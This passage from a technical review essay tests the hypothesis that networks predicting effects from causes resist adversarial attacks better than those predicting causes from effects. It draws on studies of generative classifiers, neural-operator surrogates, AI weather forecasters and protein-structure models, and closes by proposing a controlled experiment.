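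*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) extends deep CAMA, the model with a variable for the perturbation. Its generative classifier takes both the image and features from an ordinary VGG network, and is trained only on clean images. The paper reports accuracy above 80% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an epsilon of 0.05, and 50% at 0.1.

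These numbers are hard to give much weight. Zhao and colleagues describe the limit as an ℓ2 norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.05 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than a quarter of one brightness step. The usual ℓ2 limit is ten times larger. If they meant the max norm, 0.05 is larger than 8/255, and the model would have beaten the best adversarially trained network in Chen, Dong and colleagues' comparison by about ten points without any adversarial training. A gap that large would more likely come from a weak attack than from real robustness.

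The experimental set-up lists only two attacks: a single gradient step and 30 steps of PGD. The model draws latent variables at random each time it classifies, so a strong attack would need to average over many draws. This line of models descends from deep Bayes, which Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented.

### Changes that nobody chose

Some of the best results for generative classifiers concern distribution shift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) cites earlier evidence that robustness to adversarial attacks doesn't carry over to distribution shift. Success with one is therefore poor evidence of success with the other.

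Li, Kumar and Pathak compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five standard datasets. In one of these, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, but the training photographs contain very few blond men, so a classifier can take a shortcut by treating every man as not blond. The generative classifiers were a diffusion model for images and a language model for text. The discriminative classifiers included some trained in the ordinary way and others trained with three methods designed to discourage shortcuts. The researchers trained every model from scratch and chose settings without using any information about the shift between training and test data.

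The table shows accuracy after the shift or, where the data contain distinct groups, in the group that each classifier handled worst.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
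| CivilComments (online comments) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, though its lead on CelebA was tiny. On the comments, it was about 11 points less accurate than an ordinarily trained classifier when the test data resembled the training data. On the birds and satellite images, it was more accurate both before and after the shift, so the gain there may reflect a better model in general.

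Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the advantage to the difference in training objectives. Once a discriminative classifier can label most examples by a shortcut, its error on them is low, so training does little to make it learn anything else. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, so it must learn the hair as well as the face. This explanation doesn't depend on causal direction, since both kinds of classifier had the same task.

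Earlier work reported that large diffusion classifiers are robust to artificial corruptions. Li, Kumar and Pathak note that this robustness might come from extra training data or from diffusion itself, which trains a network to handle noise. Chen, Inouye and Gao tested a generative classifier that uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model instead of diffusion. The model turns an image into a sequence of tokens, from coarse to fine, and predicts each group of tokens from the earlier ones. Multiplying the predicted probabilities of the groups directly gives p(x|y), the probability of the image given a class.

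On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 1/89 of the computation. But Chen, Inouye and Gao did not find the same level of robustness to distribution shift that others had reported for diffusion classifiers. This suggests that learning p(x|y) isn't enough to produce that robustness, and that denoising may contribute to it. The language model's result on online comments is some evidence against this, since the model beat the discriminative methods without denoising, but only by 3.3 points.

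*Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) presents a method for handling distribution shift when the label and the environment both cause the image, as when a disease and a hospital's equipment both affect an X-ray. The method first learns features that reflect both influences, then keeps only what stays the same across environments for a given label. On Camelyon it reached 84.40%, compared with 65.5% for the best alternative tested. The theoretical guarantees cover unseen environments, so a gain in adversarial robustness remains a conjecture.

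### What the generative model contributes

The second prediction is about modelling p(x|y), but a diffusion classifier differs from an ordinary network in other ways, any of which might make it harder to fool. It averages over noise, uses thousands of times more computation per image and often contains a larger network.

The score-based classifier from 2021 also uses a network trained to denoise images. It calculates log p(x|y) by integration, whereas the diffusion classifier averages denoising errors over many noise levels. The score-based classifier had zero robust accuracy in both norms, compared with 35.9% and 77.0% for the diffusion classifier. The two networks weren't identical, but the gap in accuracy suggests that averaging over noise contributes a lot to robustness, as the proof of the 2024 guarantee also implies.

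Without averaging, the VAR model's estimate of p(x|y) can be unstable. When Chen, Inouye and Gao added noise to the model's internal description of an image, too little to make a visible difference, 69% of the tokens changed and the estimated likelihood shifted noticeably. Averaging the likelihood over several noisy versions made the classifier more accurate.

Randomized smoothing allows a fairer comparison, because both kinds of classifier then vote over noisy copies of the image. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, the best smoothed discriminative classifier that used neither a diffusion model nor extra data had a guaranteed accuracy of 71.0%, compared with 82.2% for the diffusion classifier. But their clean accuracies were 81.0% and 91.2%, so the gap between clean and guaranteed accuracy was similar, at 10 and 9 points. At a radius of 1, the best guaranteed accuracies were almost equal (38.0% and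 38.2%). The diffusion classifier's advantage here seems to be that it recognises noisy images better, which may be partly due to its greater computation.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also put RDC's purification step in front of an ordinary network. That combination kept 71.7% accuracy in the max norm, so replacing the ordinary network with the diffusion classifier added only 4 points, or about 20 of the 512 images. In ℓ2 the replacement added 7 points. Most of the improvement over an unprotected network came from purification, the part of the system whose evaluation is least certain. Chen, Dong and colleagues attribute some of its effect to randomness, since using one random noise level at each step, instead of all of them, greatly improved robustness.

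Some of the benefit may also come from what diffusion models learn about images, whether or not a classifier applies Bayes' rule. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trained discriminative classifiers on a diffusion model's internal features and reported good robustness without adversarial training. But *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* found that such classifiers were much less robust when the attack averaged over their randomness.

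The plain diffusion classifier therefore still provides the best evidence for the second prediction on photographs. It withstood direct gradient attacks much better than the score-based classifier, with no purification and little randomness in its gradients. The missing control is a discriminative network of the same size that averages its predictions over the same noise levels and is tested with the same attack.

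## 2021–2026: attacks on models that predict effects from causes

The claim that causal predictors are harder to fool is the most distinctive part of the direction hypothesis, and the least tested. In 2018, Kilbertus and colleagues knew of only one attack outside the anticausal direction, but few people had looked for others. That attack was on variational autoencoders, and they attributed even that one to the encoder. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) notes that research on attacks has dealt almost exclusively with classification, whereas many causal tasks involve predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature.

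Researchers have since attacked networks that forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins and solve physical equations. They weren't testing the direction hypothesis, and the causal interpretation of their results below is this report's own. No published study appears to have attacked matched causal and anticausal predictors. *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) compares the two directions only on ordinary prediction error.

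### When a changed prediction is an error

An attack on a causal predictor should count only if the prediction moves away from what the real mechanism would produce for the altered input. Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, turns this criterion into a formula. Neural operators are networks that stand in for slow numerical solvers of differential equations. If h is the network, f the solver and r the perturbation, an attacker could try to maximise any of these:

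- **Movement**, ‖h(x + r) − h(x)‖, is how far the prediction shifts.
- **Error against the old answer**, ‖h(x + r) − f(x)‖, treats the original solution as still correct.
- **True error**, ‖h(x + r) − f(x + r)‖, compares the prediction with the solver's answer for the altered input.

Only the true error meets the criterion. It is always zero for a network that matches the solver exactly, even if the other two are large.

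For example, suppose the real mechanism is f(x) = 3x and a network has learned h(x) = 3.1x. If an attacker moves x from 1 to 1.1, the prediction rises by 0.31 to 3.41, which is 0.41 away from the old correct answer of 3. But the correct answer also rises, by 0.30 to 3.3, so almost all of the change in the prediction is correct, and the true error grows only from 0.10 to 0.11.

Sun points out that earlier attacks on regression models used a fixed answer or the model's own output as the reference, because attackers could not compute the correct answer for an altered input. When a physical equation determines the answer, attackers can compute it by running the solver again.

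### Networks that stand in for physical equations

Sun attacked networks for three standard problems. In two, the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations, the network predicts a fluid's later motion from its initial motion. In the third, Darcy flow, it predicts the steady flow through a porous material from a map of the material. The input is a cause of the output in all three.

The table gives the average true error after attacks that maximised each of the three quantities. The two equations' errors are in different units, so they can't be compared with each other.

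| Equation | ℓ2 limit | Maximising movement | Maximising error against the old answer | Maximising true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers | 1 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Navier–Stokes | 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes | 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

For the Burgers equation, raising the perturbation limit eightfold did not help an attacker who only tried to change the prediction, presumably because the solver's answer changed along with the network's. An attacker who tried to increase the true error raised it more than fivefold. On one Navier–Stokes input, the true error rose from 34.8 to 263.9.

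These are real errors by the criterion, and the networks predict effects from causes, so the errors refute the strongest version of the hypothesis, that adversarial examples should be impossible in such tasks. They don't show whether adversarial examples are harder to find when predicting effects than when predicting causes, since Sun didn't train networks to recover the starting state from the later one.

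The most damaging perturbations for the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations were fine ripples. Sun had made the Burgers training inputs by smoothing random noise, so they contained little like these ripples. Schölkopf and colleagues warned about this weakness in 2012, and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) allows for it in a footnote.

Sun's training results show one practical difference from image classification, where adversarial training keeps the original labels. An attack raised the original Burgers network's error by 0.009. After training on randomly altered inputs with their old answers, the increase was 0.043, presumably because the old answers had taught the network to ignore input changes that affect the answer. When the solver recomputed the answers, the increase was 0.008, and training on adversarial inputs with recomputed answers reduced it to 0.003. On Darcy flow,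 even training with the old answers made the network more robust.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* reports attacks on networks that predict heat and coolant flow in nuclear reactors. Changing fewer than 1% of the inputs raised the relative error from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the network's design. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), a follow-up about defences, describes the problem as the network's prediction moving away from the true solution when the equation's output would barely change.

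Its reason is that the equation is well-posed, so the solution changes continuously with the input. Continuity alone doesn't limit how much the solution changes, so recomputing the solution, as Sun did, is a stronger check. But if the description is right, the network is fragile even though the mechanism it learned is stable, which undercuts one of the intuitions behind the hypothesis.

### Weather forecasts

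Weather forecasting predicts effects from causes, since today's weather causes tomorrow's. A forecast has millions of inputs, so it is closer in size to an image task than most causal problems are. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google diffusion model that predicts global weather in 12-hour steps. They altered the two most recent weather states, which GenCast uses as input, to change its forecast for two days later.

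They limited the increase in noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which is the difference between a short-range forecast and the state meteorologists later work out from observations. They tested the attack at 100 populated places around the world. At the noise limit, it could add an average of 30.7 m/s to the wind speed (enough for a hurricane), 24.6 °C to the temperature, or 221 mm to the rainfall over 12 hours.

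Imgrund and colleagues didn't run the altered states through a numerical weather model, which simulates the physics. They mention such models only for cross-checking suspicious forecasts. The attack therefore hasn't been shown to meet the criterion. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, a small change to today's weather might really produce a storm.

I think most of the change was probably the model's error. The added noise was hundreds of times smaller than the errors that forecasts normally start with, which don't usually turn an ordinary day into a hurricane within two days. In another test, Imgrund and colleagues hid the European heat wave of 2006 from the forecast, and GenCast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which they call unnaturally mild. But unlike ordinary starting errors, an attacker's noise is chosen to do the most harm, so only a simulation could settle whether the change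 was error.

An attack on another forecasting network, FourCastNet, is harder to interpret. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that random noise in the starting state had little effect on the network's average forecast. They then optimised a perturbation to make the 24-hour forecast look like the weather 120 hours ahead, and the perturbed forecast was closer to that target than to the real weather after 24 hours.

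This first attack set no limit on the size of the change. An attacker could have replaced the starting state with the weather from four days later, and a perfect model would then have predicted the target correctly. Arif and colleagues also ran restricted attacks that altered only the temperature or only one region and penalised implausible values. But they judged the forecasts against the weather that followed the unaltered state, which may not be the correct forecast for the altered one.

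Forecasting networks can also fail by reacting too little to small changes in their input. In physics-based models, the smallest differences between two starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that none of the AI weather models they trained reproduced this growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same problem in four recent models.

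By the criterion, a forecast is also wrong if it stays the same when the real weather would change. A test that measured only how much the forecast changed would count it as robust. So these networks seem to react too little to tiny random changes in their input, and GenCast probably reacts too much to changes chosen by an attacker.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that the missing sensitivity helps forecasts. Training data leave out small and fast processes, and a network trained without them doesn't pass on their rapidly growing errors. When the researchers ran Pangu-Weather, another forecasting network, in steps of one hour instead of 24, it reacted to tiny differences more like a physical model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

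### Protein structures and atomic forces

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, so predicting the shape from the sequence is largely predicting an effect from its cause. Jha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Protein Folding Neural Networks Are Not Robust*, attacked RoseTTAFold, one of the first networks to predict protein shapes accurately. They limited changes to the sequence using BLOSUM62, a scoring table in which replacing one amino acid with another counts as a smaller change if related proteins often show the same replacement. Their limit of 20 allowed changes to about five amino acids.

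For ten proteins, the predicted shape changed by 0.119 to 34.162 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), measured as the root-mean-square distance between matching parts of the two structures. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that natural proteins sharing half their sequence usually match to within about 1 ångström, so a shift of 34 looks like an error. But small changes are known to alter the whole fold in some cases, and they didn't measure the true shapes of the altered proteins.

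They did compare the original predictions with measured structures for eight of the ten proteins. The attack moved six of these predictions by 5 ångströms or more, and all six had already been wrong by 4 to 37 ångströms before the attack. The other two had been accurate to within 1.3 ångströms and moved by only 0.1 and 0.7. Eight proteins are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that the network was fragile where it had failed to learn the mechanism, which is again compatible with the 2021 version of the hypothesis.

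*On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) tested AlphaFold on 111 proteins related to COVID-19 under the same limits, and again reported very large changes in the predicted shape. It also proved that finding the smallest change that fools such a network is NP-complete. So attacking a causal predictor can also be a hard search problem, though only in the worst case.

*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) found the opposite error in AlphaFold 3. It compared the model's predictions with measured structures of proteins that differed by a single amino acid. When the change strongly deformed the real protein, AlphaFold 3 tended to predict the undeformed shape. The comparison with experiments confirms that these were errors, although no attack was involved.

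In *AlphaInterp*, researchers made harmful amino-acid substitutions in 400 proteins, and the predicted structures barely changed until more than 40% of the sequence was different. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes similar behaviour and suggests that memorisation may explain it. If so, a standard attack that looks for large changes in the predicted structure would make the network look better than it is.

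However, protein prediction isn't a purely causal task. AlphaFold and RoseTTAFold also use related sequences from other species. A protein that folds badly is less likely to survive natural selection, so today's sequences are partly an effect of which shapes worked. A defender of the hypothesis could attribute any fragility to this anticausal part.

Learned interatomic potentials avoid that complication. These networks take the positions of a group of atoms and predict the group's energy and the forces on the atoms. A quantum-mechanical calculation can supply a reference answer for any altered arrangement, so the criterion is easy to apply. But chemists mostly use attacks on these networks to find useful training data. For instance, *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (2023) attacks a network for a small molecule, alanine dipeptide,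 by searching for arrangements that maximize the network's estimated uncertainty, regardless of its actual error.

Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks*, say that little is known about potentials' actual errors on such arrangements. They calibrated the uncertainty so that a user can ask for arrangements with a chosen error. This shows that attacks can find real errors in potentials, but searching for a chosen error doesn't measure how small a perturbation can cause it.

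### The same network trained forwards and backwards

Hassanzadeh and colleagues came closest to the matched comparison that the hypothesis needs. They trained some networks to forecast the weather and others to "backcast" it, which is anticausal because it means predicting the earlier state from the later one. The two kinds of network had the same design, training data and loss function, and differed only in which state was the input.

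On historical weather data, forecasts were useful for 9.1 days and backcasts for 6.5, so predicting the cause was harder, as Kilbertus and colleagues would expect. In theory, it should be much harder than that. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere. A simulation run backwards has to amplify those differences, as in removing blur from a photograph, and its errors quickly grow very large.

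But when Hassanzadeh and colleagues added small random perturbations, the forecasts spread apart at nearly the same rate as the backcasts. The trained network didn't reproduce the instability of the true inverse. In experiments with the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow and 256 fast variables, backcasts did become unstable, but only when the network trained on all the variables at very short time steps. So an unstable inverse can make an anticausal network unstable, but coarse training data can hide the instability.

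Forecasts and backcasts that spread equally can also differ in error. Altering today's weather should change tomorrow's but can't change yesterday's, so all of the spread in a backcast is error. For larger perturbations, the forecasts spread about as fast as those of physical models, so much of their spread may have been correct. For the smallest perturbations, they spread too slowly, which is also an error. Because the perturbations were random, none of this shows how either network would respond to an attack.

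### A controlled test

A fair test could use artificial data from a known generator. Researchers would choose the cause, a row of 1,000 brightness values, at random and without regard to the mechanism that produces the effect. The mechanism would blur the row slightly and add a little noise, so the effect would also be a row of 1,000 values. The researchers would train two networks of the same design on the same pairs, one to predict the effect from the cause and the other to predict the cause from the effect. They would rescale both rows to the same overall variation and let an attacker change either input by the same share of its ℓ2 norm, such as 1%.

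For the causal network, the generator then supplies the correct answer by running the altered cause through the blur with the original noise. For the anticausal network, the correct answer is still the original cause, because altering an effect doesn't change what produced it. The researchers count only how much the alteration increases each network's error. The attacks need each network's exact gradients. Attacks on the causal network also need the generator's gradients, because Sun found that attacks that ignored the solver's gradients were usually weaker.

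An exact causal predictor always passes this test, but an exact anticausal one may fail, because undoing a blur magnifies small changes in fine detail. The researchers should therefore also attack the best possible anticausal predictor, which they can calculate from the generator, to separate errors caused by the task from errors caused by the network.

This generator blurs the row, so the anticausal network has to sharpen it. With this generator alone, the test could not separate the effect of causal direction from the effect of sharpening. A second generator should sharpen the row instead, so that the causal network has to amplify fine detail and the anticausal network has to smooth it. The noise should make up the same share of the effect in both generators.

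If the causal network's error rises less than the anticausal network's under both generators, and the two have similar accuracy on unaltered inputs, the result supports the direction hypothesis. If the causal network does no better under either generator, the hypothesis is wrong for these tasks. If the network that has to sharpen is always the more fragile one, amplification causes the fragility, regardless of the direction of prediction.

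That last result would still allow a weaker hypothesis, that anticausal predictors have to amplify input changes more often because natural mechanisms tend to smooth out differences. The slope result of Daniušis and colleagues suggests this in one dimension. Researchers could test the hypothesis by repeating the experiment with many mechanisms from physics and chemistry, chosen before anyone runs an attack.

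Hassanzadeh and colleagues have already trained networks on the Lorenz 96 system to predict effects from causes and causes from effects, and the system's equations can give the true effect of any altered starting state. The remaining steps are to replace their random perturbations with attacks and to judge each network's predictions against the correct answer for its direction.
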